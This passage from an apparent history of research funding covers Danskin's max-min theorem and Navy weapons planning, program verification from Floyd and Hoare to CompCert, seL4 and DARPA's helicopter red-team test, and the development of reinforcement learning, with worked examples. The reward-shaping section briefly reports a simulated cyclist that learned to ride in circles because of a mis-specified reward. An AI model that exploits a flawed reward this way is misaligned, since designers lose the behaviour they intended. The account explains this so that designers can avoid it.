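A small example shows how much the order of moves matters. Two cities are worth 3 and 2. The defender has one battery, which always stops an attack on the city it protects, and the attacker has one missile. If the attacker can see the battery, the defender should protect the larger city and will lose 2. If the battery is hidden, the defender can choose at random, protecting the larger city with probability 0.6. The expected loss is then 1.2 whether the missile goes to the larger city (0.4 × 3) or the smaller one (0.6 × 2), which is 0.8 less than when the battery is visible.

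### Danskin's theorem

To improve a defence step by step, a planner needs to know how the worst-case loss changes as the defence changes. This looks difficult because the opponent's best attack may change too. Let θ stand for the defender's choice, δ for the attacker's, S for the set of possible attacks and g(θ, δ) for the loss. The worst-case loss is

φ(θ) = max over δ in S of g(θ, δ)

Danskin's theorem is that, if a single attack δ* is the worst one at θ, then

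∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst attack, so the planner can find that attack, treat it as fixed and calculate the gradient.

One example is g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −10 and 10. The worst attack is δ = θ whenever θ is within the same limits, so φ(θ) = θ²/2. At θ = 3, the worst attack is δ = 3 and the slope of φ is 3. With δ held at 3, the slope of g with respect to θ is also 3, which agrees with the theorem.

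The example also shows why the attacker's response can be ignored for very small changes in θ. Raising θ from 3 to 3.1 raises the loss from 4.5 to 4.8 if the attack stays at 3, and to 4.805 if the attacker adjusts. Halving the change in θ would cut the extra 0.005 to a quarter of its size. The adjustment adds so little because the attack already maximized the loss at θ = 3, so moving it slightly gains almost nothing.

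The theorem requires the set of attacks to be compact, which Danskin (1967), in *The directional derivative*, says readers may take to mean closed and bounded in ordinary space. The loss must be differentiable in θ for every attack, and both the loss and this gradient must vary continuously with θ and δ. The simple formula also requires the worst attack to be unique.

If several attacks tie for worst, φ may have a kink. Danskin's general result then gives the slope of φ in any direction h as the largest value of h · ∇_θ g among the tied attacks. For example, if g(θ, δ) = (θ + δ)² with δ between −1 and 1, the attacks 1 and −1 tie for worst at θ = 0, with gradients 2 and −2. Someone who looks only at δ = 1 would reduce θ, but at θ = −0.1 the attack δ = −1 raises the worst-case loss from 1 to 1.21.

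Mądry and colleagues overlooked this possibility when they applied the theorem to neural networks. They concluded that stepping against a nonzero gradient at any worst case would reduce the worst-case loss. Their proof shows that a step along the gradient increases the loss, but at a kink, a step in the opposite direction can also increase it. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (2023) gives a counterexample that holds for any step size.

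An attack that isn't the worst one causes a different problem. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the attacker maximises max(x, 0)² for x between −1 and 1. The worst case is x = 1, but the function is flat wherever x is negative, so a search that begins there may never leave, in which case it returns a gradient of zero and training stops. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their search found only approximate worst cases and that their networks' losses were not smooth everywhere. They relied on experiments to show that the method worked anyway. The theorem therefore gave them reason to expect the method to work on their networks, but did not prove that it would.

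### What the Navy wanted from max-min theory

Danskin's book gives his address as the Center for Naval Analyses. *The Story of CNA* (Boroughs, 2017) traces the center's origins to civilian scientists' work in the Second World War. According to a Marine captain's thesis, *An Investigation of Solutions to Allocation Problems* (Clark, 1964), Danskin was at the Institute of Naval Studies in 1963, lecturing to officers on how to divide weapons among targets. The Navy therefore appears to have supported the finished theory, although the original problem came from RAND's work for the Air Force.

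Phipps (1967), in *Optimum System Choice for Strategic Retaliation*, a Navy report, shows what the service hoped to get from it. The Navy wanted an objective way to compare weapons that would have to survive a surprise attack before striking back. Phipps distinguished missiles in fixed silos, which are easy to find but hard to destroy, from submarines and other mobile systems, which are hard to find but easy to destroy. If the enemy spends Y on hunting a mobile system, the fraction that survives is

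e^(−AY)

where A measures the system's vulnerability. Each side has a fixed budget, and the enemy sees what the other has bought before deciding what to hunt.

Phipps found that the best plan includes at most one type of silo-based missile but several mobile systems. Spending on each mobile system worth buying should be proportional to 1/A, where A measures the system's vulnerability. A system twice as vulnerable as another should get half as much money, even if it carries more explosive power per dollar, because the enemy will concentrate on whatever is most rewarding to destroy. Phipps argued from this that a country with a small budget needs variety most. The conclusion suited the Navy, which operated the Polaris missile submarines. Phipps had used invented figures to keep the report unclassified.

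### What the two services could have foreseen

By 1967 the Air Force had good practical reasons to be satisfied with dynamic programming, which researchers had applied to production, scheduling and logistics as well as to military problems. There were also signs of a connection with learning. Bellman and two colleagues had studied an equation from "learning processes" in 1951, though they never published their long paper on it. Lambert and colleagues also cite a 1965 engineering paper on reinforcement learning. An attentive programme manager could have guessed that the method would matter to machines that learn, but not that it would help train chatbots.

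The Navy had much less information to judge by. Danskin had taken about fifteen years to develop his theory from the problem he met at RAND, and in 1966 the only use he suggested for it outside military planning and operations research was in economics. A naval reviewer could reasonably have judged the theory by its value for choosing weapons.

Even the people closest to the work were poor at predicting its uses. Bellman invented dynamic programming for decisions under uncertainty and took several years to see that it also applied to control engineering, where it became a standard tool. He admitted that he should have noticed sooner and warned that hindsight makes scientific developments look far more logical than they were.

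## 1967–2014: Proving programs correct

While Danskin was finishing his theory for the Navy, another part of the US Department of Defense was paying for research on how to prove that a computer program works. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification on every possible input, whereas testing covers only some inputs. The proof is usually checked by a computer.

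### From flowcharts to Hoare logic

Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a statement about the variables to every arrow in a program's flowchart. To verify the program, one shows for each command that if the statement on the way in is true, the statement on the way out will be true. The statement on the last arrow then describes the result. In a footnote, Floyd said the work was funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), which funds research for the Department of Defense. He credited the underlying ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, starts the history with a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. ARPA therefore funded the development of a rigorous general method, but not the original idea.

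In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, turned Floyd's method into rules for program text, now known as Hoare logic. Tony Hoare had recently left the computer industry for Queen's University Belfast, and he acknowledged no grant. His rules deal with claims that textbooks now write as

{P} Q {R}

This means that if the precondition P is true before program Q runs, the postcondition R will be true when Q finishes.

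### Proving a five-line program

Hoare's example divides x by y, using only whole numbers from zero upwards. It subtracts y repeatedly and ends with a quotient q and a remainder r:

1. r := x
2. q := 0
3. while y ≤ r, repeat lines 4 and 5:
4. r := r − y
5. q := q + 1

If x is 17 and y is 5, r falls from 17 to 12, then 7, then 2, while q rises from 0 to 3, so the answer is 3 with remainder 2. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and r < y.

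The loop can run any number of times, so a proof can't follow each round separately. It needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true when the loop starts and that every round keeps true. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q, and the proof has three steps:

- After lines 1 and 2, r equals x and q equals 0. The invariant becomes x = x + y × 0, which is true.
- Suppose the invariant is true when a round begins. Lines 4 and 5 replace r with r − y and q with q + 1. Since (r − y) + y × (q + 1) = r + y × q, the total is still x.
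- The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so r < y. Together with the invariant, this is the postcondition.

Hoare's fully formal version takes 12 lines, and he called it "excessively tedious".

If y is 0, line 4 changes nothing and the program runs forever. The proof is still valid, because it covers only runs that finish. Floyd proved that a program finishes by finding a quantity that falls at every step and can't fall forever. With the precondition y > 0, r is such a quantity, since it drops by at least 1 each round and never goes below 0.

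### Searching every state

In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France independently developed model checking, which searches all of a system's states instead of looking for a proof. The NSF supported Clarke and Emerson, while Queille and Sifakis worked at a public laboratory in Grenoble.

Suppose two programs, A and B, share a printer. Each can be idle, ready (having seen that the printer is free) or printing, so the pair has nine possible states. A program can go from idle to ready whenever the other isn't printing, and from ready to printing at any time. A model checker starts with both idle, follows every possible move and finds that both can print at once if both become ready before either starts printing. Tests could miss this fault for years, because it occurs only when the programs check the printer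 at almost the same moment.

The difficulty is the one that Bellman met in dynamic programming. Twenty programs with three conditions each have about 3.5 billion joint states.

Satisfiability (SAT) solvers can often search very large state spaces without checking each state. A SAT solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. An engineer can represent each relevant bit of memory by a variable and write a formula that is true exactly when the program goes wrong in a particular way. Any solution describes a bug, and if no solution exists, the program can't go wrong in that way.

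No known method is quick on every such formula, but solvers have improved greatly on the ones that occur in practice. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes an experiment that ran ten years of competition winners on the same machine. The best solver from 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best from 2011 needed 40 seconds.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers also handle integers, arrays and other structures. To check the second step of the division proof, an SMT solver would search for numbers that satisfy x = r + y × q and y ≤ r but not x = (r − y) + y × (q + 1). There are none, so the step is correct. Floyd had proposed much the same arrangement in 1967, with the programmer supplying a statement for each loop and a machine doing the rest.

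Private money was important to this work. Microsoft Research developed Z3, one of the most widely used SMT solvers, and employed Leonardo de Moura when he began the proof assistant Lean in 2013. It had hired Hoare in 1999, when he retired from university.

### Proof assistants with a small kernel

Heiser (2020) notes in *Verification and seL4* that theorem proving can handle even infinitely many states but takes a great deal of labour. In a proof assistant, a person supplies the main steps of an argument and the software fills in details and checks them.

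Software that checks proofs might itself contain bugs. Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner's group built in the 1970s with British research council money, reduced this risk by allowing only a small kernel of code to create theorems. A bug outside the kernel can make a proof fail but can't turn a false statement into a theorem. An earlier version of LCF came from Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which ARPA largely funded. Isabelle, which began at Cambridge, and Coq, from the French government's computing institute Inria, also use small kernels.

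### A verified compiler and a verified kernel

Two projects published in 2009 showed that proof assistants could be used to verify practical software. One verified a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a processor. A bug in a compiler can make a correct program misbehave. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy proved in Coq that code compiled by his C compiler, CompCert, has the same observable behaviour as the original program, provided the original never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The code that assigns variables to the processor's registers was hard to verify directly, so Leroy left it unverified and proved the correctness of a simple checker that rejects its wrong answers.

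An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can compromise everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used Isabelle to prove that their kernel's C code always behaves as its specification describes. The kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop, provided the hardware and the unverified parts work. Students' use of the kernel and work to adapt it to another processor had already uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

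| | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | About 5,900 lines of Coq | 8,700 lines of C, of which 7,500 verified |
| Proof | About 32,000 lines of Coq | 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries |
| Effort | About 3 person-years in all | 2.2 person-years for the kernel, about 20 for the proof |
| Speed | Compiled code 12% slower than with a standard compiler's second optimisation level | Messages about 10% slower than on a fast unverified kernel |
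| Payer | Inria and the French National Research Agency | Australian government, through the research centre NICTA |

Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took so much more work. A compiler's correctness is easy to state, whereas nobody can say concisely what a kernel should do. A compiler also works in separate stages that can be verified one at a time, but the parts of a kernel depend on each other. In addition, nine of the 20 person-years went into reusable tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a second kernel would take only six person-years.

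Both proofs rested on assumptions, and testing showed that these mattered. In 2011 John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers after testing them with random programs. According to Fisher and colleagues, the bugs in CompCert were in a part that Leroy had not verified and in its model of the hardware. Testing that used six years of processor time found no errors in the verified part. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, extended the seL4 proof to the kernel's binary code, so users no longer had to trust the C compiler.

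### The helicopter test

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) aimed to protect vehicles from remote attack. Fisher and colleagues, who ran it, write that the existence of seL4 and CompCert, which came from public research in Australia and France respectively, was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it.

A red team of professional hackers took control of an ordinary quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote much of its software in languages that rule out common errors, and proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message without valid credentials. The red team could not break into the new version, although it had six weeks and access to the source code.

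The next test included the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The researchers used seL4 to separate critical software from an unverified Linux system, then gave the red team full control of Linux. The attackers could not break out of Linux or disturb the flight of either vehicle. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

This is good evidence that a small verified core can protect a system made mostly of ordinary software. The evidence does not cover every kind of attack, because DARPA excluded physical access and assumed that the hardware was correct. Wider use has been slow. *Provable Security*, a Pentagon briefing from May 2026 (Shull, 2026), counted more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's methods to military procurement programmes. But a Senate committee had just told the Pentagon to produce a strategy for using them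 more widely, and the briefing listed a shortage of experts among the obstacles.

### The objection that nobody would read the proofs

Long before these successes, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail. Floyd had earlier credited Perlis's ideas. The Army Research Office and the NSF paid for the work, so public money supported critics of verification as well as its advocates.

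De Millo and colleagues mainly argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it, generalise it and use it, finding mistakes along the way, rather than because of formal logic. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. They argued that nobody would read thousands of lines of program verification, so there would be no grounds to trust it. They also argued that verification would not scale, because real systems are full of special cases and change constantly. Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that the paper made excellent observations but judged verification by its most naive supporters.

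CompCert and seL4 disproved the claim that no useful system could be verified. Small proof-checking kernels also address much of the worry that nobody will read the proofs, since people can inspect the checker instead of 200,000 lines of proof. They still have to examine the assumptions. Regehr tested verified software with random programs, and DARPA had hackers attack it, roughly as sceptical colleagues look for errors in a theorem.

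The argument about scale has held up better. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues put the limit for the most demanding proofs at around 100,000 lines of code, when companies had programs of several million. Changing verified code also took a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of seL4's code, but re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. These figures date from before AI systems could write proofs.

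### The specification problem

De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that people's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so at some stage a person has to translate one into the other without a proof. No later result has weakened this point.

Even the specification of Hoare's division program can be met by a program that doesn't divide. Its postcondition is x = r + y × q and r < y. A program that sets x, r and q to 0 satisfies this for every positive y, because the postcondition allows x to change. A proof assistant would accept a proof that this program meets the postcondition. Once someone notices the omission, they can fix it by requiring that x and y keep their original values.

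Klein and colleagues accepted that their proof does not guarantee that seL4's specification describes what users expect, but they argued that the specification is a third as long as the C code and easier to reason about. That helps much less with a chatbot than with a kernel, because kernel designers know fairly exactly what a kernel should do, while nobody has written a formal specification of a good answer. Researchers who later verified neural networks proved narrower properties, for example that small changes to an image would not change the label the network assigned to it.

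### The prospects in 1980 and in 2000

In 1980 a funder would have seen a sound theory with few practical results. In the most serious attempt to apply it to a real system, a secure version of Unix at UCLA, researchers had completed 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs in five person-years. The simplifications this required made the kernel about ten times slower. Hoare, who invented the theory, recalled in *Retrospective* (2009) that in 1968 he had expected no widespread industrial use until after he retired, which turned out to be right. A programme manager who needed results within ten years would have had good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

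By 2000 chip makers were using model checking, and both solvers and computers were improving fast. But the only completed proof of a kernel's code covered 320 lines for a highly idealised system, and there was little demand for proofs from the software industry. Many people had expected a disaster to create that demand, but when a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, managers responded with more testing. According to Hoare, attacks by hackers finally interested the industry in proofs, because they exploit faults that no reasonable testing would find. He called this development "totally unpredicted and unpredictable".

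In 2000, the technical case for funding verification was therefore reasonable, but the commercial case was weak. The French and Australian governments were nevertheless backing CompCert and seL4 by about 2005, and DARPA started HACMS only after both had succeeded.

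## 1972–2002: Reinforcement learning outside the mainstream

Unlike dynamic programming, reinforcement learning doesn't require knowing the rewards and probabilities in advance, because the system tries actions and learns which ones lead to rewards. Psychologists had long studied this kind of learning in animals, and a few early computer scientists had built machines that did it. But by the 1970s, most AI researchers had moved on to other methods, such as programs built from experts' rules. Interest in reinforcement learning revived with an Air Force scientist's theory about the brain.

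### Neurons as hedonists

In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972), Harry Klopf proposed that every neuron seeks pleasure and avoids pain. He wrote the report at an Air Force laboratory near Boston, where the Air Force supported his postdoctoral post. Klopf argued that living things aim to maximise something, and that homeostasis, a steady state in which temperature and other conditions stay within safe limits, is only a means to it. The usual view was that homeostasis was itself the aim.

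Klopf suggested that excitation is pleasure for a neuron and inhibition is pain. After firing, the neuron waits a few hundred milliseconds or more. If further excitation arrives, the neuron strengthens the excitatory connections that made it fire, so it will fire more readily in similar circumstances. If inhibition arrives, the neuron strengthens the inhibitory connections that were active at the time and will fire less readily.

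Klopf compared neurons in a brain to people in a society. Aristotle held that people seek happiness, so Klopf suggested that neurons might too. He admitted that this reasoning was not rigorous. The same report also proposed a solution to the mind–body problem and included a section on restructuring social systems. A panel of specialists could plausibly have rejected it.

Richard Sutton found Klopf's work in the Stanford library while studying psychology there, and wrote to him. In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Sutton recalls that Klopf got the Air Force to fund the project at the University of Massachusetts because he thought machine learning had narrowed to pattern recognition. Klopf suggested that Sutton apply there. Sutton arrived about a year after Andrew Barto, who had joined in 1977. Sutton and Barto later dedicated the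 second edition of their textbook to Klopf's memory.

### Years of freedom and years without money

Barto's October 2025 article in Communications of the ACM describes the first years as idyllic. He had no faculty meetings to attend and no pressure to publish anything beyond the reports he owed the Air Force. He calls the research "purely curiosity-driven", which fits the way he and Sutton worked better than it fits their contract, which named intended uses such as speech recognition.

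NSF later supported the work through its division for electrical and communications engineering, again in return for reports. The Air Force also remained a funder. In 1991, Sutton and colleagues acknowledged grant AFOSR-89-0526, whose number suggests a start in 1989, twelve years after the first contract. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* lists six NSF programmes that funded Barto, but the list covers his whole career and includes the National Robotics Initiative, which began in 2011.

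Barto's article mentions no gaps in this support. Seven months earlier, he had said in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* that there were periods when he "could not get funding" because his subject was unfashionable and he refused to change it. He did not say when this happened or who turned him down. The two accounts are compatible, since the gaps could have fallen between grants. But Barto's article, which argues for federal funding, makes the support seem steadier than it was.

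The article's graph shows that citations to Barto's publications grew slowly at first, then faster as reinforcement learning spread. Barto concludes that ideas can need a long "incubation" period. His own did, but early citations to a line of work that never succeeded would have looked much the same. By 2025, more than 70,000 academic papers had cited Barto and Sutton's 1998 textbook, according to Axios, and the two had won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize.

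### A critic in place of a teacher

Most learning systems of the time worked by correcting errors. Suppose the right output is 10 and the system produces 7. A teacher reports an error of −3, which gives the direction and size of the correction. In reinforcement learning, a critic only scores the 7, so the system has to try another output, such as 8, to find out whether it scores higher. Barto therefore considers "trial and error" a misleading name for reinforcement learning and prefers "trial and evaluation".

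In their 1981 report to the Air Force, Barto and Sutton explained that a critic can judge an action without knowing the best one, so reinforcement learning can tackle problems that nobody knows how to solve. The drawback is that the system can't determine when it has finished. An error-correcting system has the right answer when its error is zero, but a reinforcement learner has to keep exploring because another action may always score higher.

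Earlier researchers had often confused reinforcement learning with error correction. Barto's 2019 article in AI Magazine gives the example of Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, who described their error-correcting rule in 1960 as a form of trial and error. Barto thinks reinforcement learning was neglected partly because people believed they were already studying it.

Learning is harder still when the critic rarely gives feedback. A chess player gets one result at the end of a game and has to work out which moves led to it. In 1981 Barto and Sutton wrote that no general method could handle such cases. They compared the problem to finding a mountain peak on a flat plain, with no slope to show which way to walk. They suggested that a system could build its own "foothills" by learning which situations tend to lead to reward and treating those situations as rewarding in themselves.

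### Balancing a pole

Barto, Sutton and Anderson put this idea into practice in *Neuronlike Adaptive Elements That Can Solve Difficult Learning Control Problems* (1983). A computer had to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right along a track. It received only a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of the track, and no instructions about when to push.

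The system had an actor, which chose the pushes, and a critic, which learned to predict failure. If the critic rated failure as more likely just after a push, the actor became less likely to repeat that push in that situation, even though the pole was still up. Donald Michie and Roger Chambers had already balanced a pole by trial and error in 1968. The learning critic was new, and it gave the actor feedback at every step instead of only when the pole fell.

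### Temporal-difference learning

The critic used temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in his 1984 dissertation. He studied it separately from any larger system in Sutton (1988), *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. A conventional learner compares each prediction with the final outcome. A temporal-difference learner compares it with the next prediction:

new P_t = P_t + α (P_t+1 − P_t)

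where P_t is the prediction at time t and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the system learns. At the last step, the outcome takes the place of the next prediction.

Sutton used a weather forecaster as an example. Suppose the forecaster puts Saturday's chance of rain at 50% on Wednesday, 75% on Thursday and 60% on Friday, and it rains on Saturday. With α = 0.2, the forecasts for days that look like these three change as follows.

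| Day | Old forecast | Next forecast or outcome | New forecast, temporal-difference | New forecast, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 50% | 75% | 55% | 60% |
| Thursday | 75% | 60% | 72% | 80% |
| Friday | 60% | 100% | 68% | 68% |

The conventional learner raises Thursday's forecast because it eventually rained, while the temporal-difference learner lowers it because Friday's evidence made rain look less likely. Lowering it can be better when the outcome was partly luck. If a chess player reaches a position that has led to a loss in nine games out of ten and then wins, the move that led there was still probably a bad one.

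Sutton showed that the two methods are the two ends of a range covered by a general method, TD(λ). It passes each change back to the earlier forecasts, multiplied by λ once for each extra day back. The changes in the table are +25, −15 and +40 points, which add up to Wednesday's whole error of 50. With λ = 1, Wednesday's forecast rises by 0.2 × 50 = 10 points, as in the conventional method. With λ = 0, it rises by 0.2 × 25 = 5 points. With λ = 0.5, it rises by 0.2 × (25 − 7.5 + 10) = 5.5 points.

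When rewards arrive along the way, the rule for the value V of a state becomes

new V(s) = V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. If the values are right for the policy that the system follows, the part in square brackets averages zero, which is the Bellman equation for that policy. The system needs no table of probabilities, because experience supplies the next state.

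Sutton developed temporal-difference learning from theories of animal learning rather than from dynamic programming. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already used a similar method in the 1950s. Barto writes in AI Magazine that the connection with Bellman's work surprised him most, and that Samuel and Bellman seem never to have cited each other. Barto, Sutton and Watkins later described the pole balancer's critic in terms of dynamic programming. The research that the Air Force had earlier funded at RAND therefore helped to explain why temporal-difference learning works, but there is little sign that it supplied the idea.

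### Q-learning

The rule above estimates how good a policy is. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge, finds the best one. It stores a value Q(s, a) for taking each action a in each state s, and after every action it makes the correction

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

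Take the machine from the section on dynamic programming, with a discount factor of 0.8 and α of 0.5. Suppose the owner currently values running a good machine at 20, running a worn one at 10 and repairing a worn one at 5. The owner tries a repair, loses 2 and finds the machine in good order the next day. The target is −2 + 0.8 × 20 = 14, so the value of a repair rises from 5 to 9.5, halfway to the target. A second repair with the same result raises it to 11.75, so repairing a worn machine now looks better than running it, and the owner has learned this without knowing how often machines wear out.

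The maximum in the formula also lets the owner experiment, because Q-learning works out the value of the best policy even while the system follows another one. Its estimates converge to the correct values if the system keeps trying every action in every state and reduces α suitably over time. In 1991, Sutton and colleagues used this result to describe reinforcement learning, for an audience of control engineers, as a simple way to control systems with unknown probabilities.

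### The policy gradient

A system can also adjust its policy directly. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to do this for neural networks that choose their outputs partly at random. Let π(a) be the probability that a policy with parameters θ chooses action a, and r(a) the reward for it. The expected reward is

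J(θ) = Σ π(a) r(a)

where the sum covers all actions. Its gradient is Σ r(a) ∇π(a), but a system that has tried only one action can't calculate this, because it doesn't know the other rewards. The solution is an identity from calculus. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so

∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a)

and substituting this gives

∇J(θ) = Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a)

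This is an average over the actions the policy takes. The system can therefore act once, multiply the reward by ∇log π(a) and use the result as an estimate of the gradient. A single estimate may be far off, but the estimates are right on average.

Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward so far, from each reward makes the estimates more reliable. It leaves the average estimate unchanged because the probabilities always add up to 1, so Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = 0. Suppose a policy chooses the first of two actions with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Then ∇log π is 1 − p for the first action and −p for the second. If p is 0.5 and the rewards are 11 and 9, the two estimates are 5.5 and −4.5, which average 0.5. With a baseline of 10, the rewards become 1 and −1, and both estimates are exactly 0.5.

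Williams also covered the case where a system makes a series of choices and then receives a single reward. The system adds up ∇log π for all the choices and multiplies the total by the reward. Training a language model on one score for a whole answer is the same kind of problem, because the model chooses many tokens before it gets the score.

In 1999 Sutton and three colleagues at AT&T proved the policy gradient theorem for tasks with many states:

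∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. The theorem shows that no term for the gradient of d is needed, even though changing the policy also changes which states the system visits. Such a term would be hard to estimate without a model of the environment. The theorem also shows that a learned critic can supply Q under certain conditions. This gave methods with an actor and a critic, like the pole balancer of 1983, a firmer theoretical basis sixteen years later.

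The ordinary gradient has the drawback that it depends on how the designer happened to write the policy. In the example with two actions, the gradient is 2p(1 − p). If p is 0.01, it is only about 0.02, so a policy that almost always picks the worse action barely learns. Sham Kakade's natural gradient (2001) corrects for this:

natural gradient = F⁻¹ ∇J(θ)

where F is the average of ∇log π multiplied by its own transpose, and measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to each parameter. In the example F is p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is 2 whatever the value of p. It points in the direction of greatest improvement for a given small change in the policy's behaviour. PPO, an algorithm that developers later used to train chatbots, also limits how much each update changes the policy.

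### Which rewards are safe to add

Temporal-difference learning generates its own intermediate feedback by learning to predict later rewards, but a designer can also add rewards for progress. This is known as reward shaping, and it can change what the system learns to do. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles because they had rewarded it for riding towards a goal but had not penalised it for riding away.

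Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 which additions are safe. The designer gives every state a number, Φ(s), and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. In the discounted total, the Φ of every state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and no action can change that. The best policy therefore stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that for any other kind of addition there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

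When the discount factor is 0.4, leaving a worn machine as it is has a value of 5 and repairing it has a value of 4.5. A bonus of 1 for every repair raises the value of repairing to 5.5 and makes repair the better choice. A safe version of the bonus sets Φ at 2.5 for a good machine and 0 for a worn one. A repair still earns 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, but the owner now loses points when the machine wears out, and the value of a good machine falls from 16.25 to 13.75. A repair is then worth −2 + 1 + 0.4 × 13.75 = 4.5, the same as without the bonus.

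The theorem is directly relevant to alignment because it specifies when a designer can make a goal easier to learn without changing it. But like the Bellman equation, it takes the original reward as given. A year later Ng and Russell turned to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from behaviour.

### What companies and charities paid for

After his doctorate, Sutton spent nine years at GTE, where he wrote the 1988 paper. According to *A Rewarding Line of Work* in Communications of the ACM, he then returned to Massachusetts as an "unpaid, part-time" senior research scientist, and he and Barto wrote the first edition of their textbook in that period. NSF's announcement of the Turing Award mentions the post but not that it was unpaid. Sutton next joined AT&T, where he worked on the policy gradient theorem. Kakade was at the Gatsby Unit in London, which depends largely on a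 private charity.

IBM funded the most striking demonstration, TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro described in 1992. The program combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network and learned backgammon by playing against itself. It came close to the level of the world's best players. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and Barto's group estimated that conventional dynamic programming would have needed over 1,000 years to go through them once on the fastest computers of the day. TD-Gammon avoided this by learning from positions that came up in play, which took upwards of a million games.

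### Whether others would have got there

Barto's claim that only basic-research funding could have supported the first project is probably right about Klopf's theory, but reinforcement learning may not have needed the project. In the Soviet Union, Mikhail Tsetlin had already studied automata that learn from reward, although they could not distinguish between situations. Paul Werbos connected dynamic programming with learning in 1977. Sutton's 1988 paper names several other researchers who had used methods like his, including Ian Witten in 1977 and John Holland. Someone would probably have combined these ideas eventually, but the Air Force paid for a small group to spend years comparing them, and the field may have developed much sooner as a result.

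The project also did not owe its success to Klopf being right about neurons. In experiments from the late 1980s onwards, Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine-releasing neurons respond strongly to unexpected rewards. As an animal learns, the response shifts to earlier signs of the reward, much as the errors in temporal-difference learning do. The discovery was important for neuroscience, but Barto concedes that it does not directly support Klopf's idea that individual neurons seek reward.

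### What a reviewer could have known in 1985

By 1985, the evidence for renewing the work was one good demonstration, the pole balancer, and a dissertation on a promising method of prediction. The researchers had been cautious in their 1981 report, calling their results "only a small step" and leaving vision and speech, the Air Force's stated interests, for the future. In *Structural Learning In Connectionist Systems*, Barto and Anderson (1985) wrote that it was far from easy to devise methods by which networks could learn.

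Much of the evidence for reinforcement learning came later, including Q-learning, TD-Gammon and the dopamine findings. Sutton admitted in 1988 that until then nobody had understood in theory how or why temporal-difference methods worked. Reinforcement learning also had a strong rival in backpropagation, which other researchers made popular in 1986. It trained networks with several layers much faster than the reinforcement learning methods Barto's group had been using.

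A reviewer could reasonably have renewed a small grant because of the pole balancer, since a few researchers and their computers cost little by the Air Force's standards. Funding expert systems, which most of the field then preferred, would have been just as reasonable. The reviewer would have found no sign in the file that the work would one day help make AI systems do what people want.

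## 1976–2009: A calculus of cause and effect

A reinforcement learner finds out what its actions do by trying them. Doctors and economists often have only records of what other people did, and these can be misleading. From the 1970s onwards, researchers developed a mathematical language for interventions, in which someone sets a variable to a chosen value. They also worked out when records alone are enough to predict an intervention's result. Like Wright's path analysis, much of this language uses arrows between variables. An early version came from work for US defence agencies.

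### Influence diagrams

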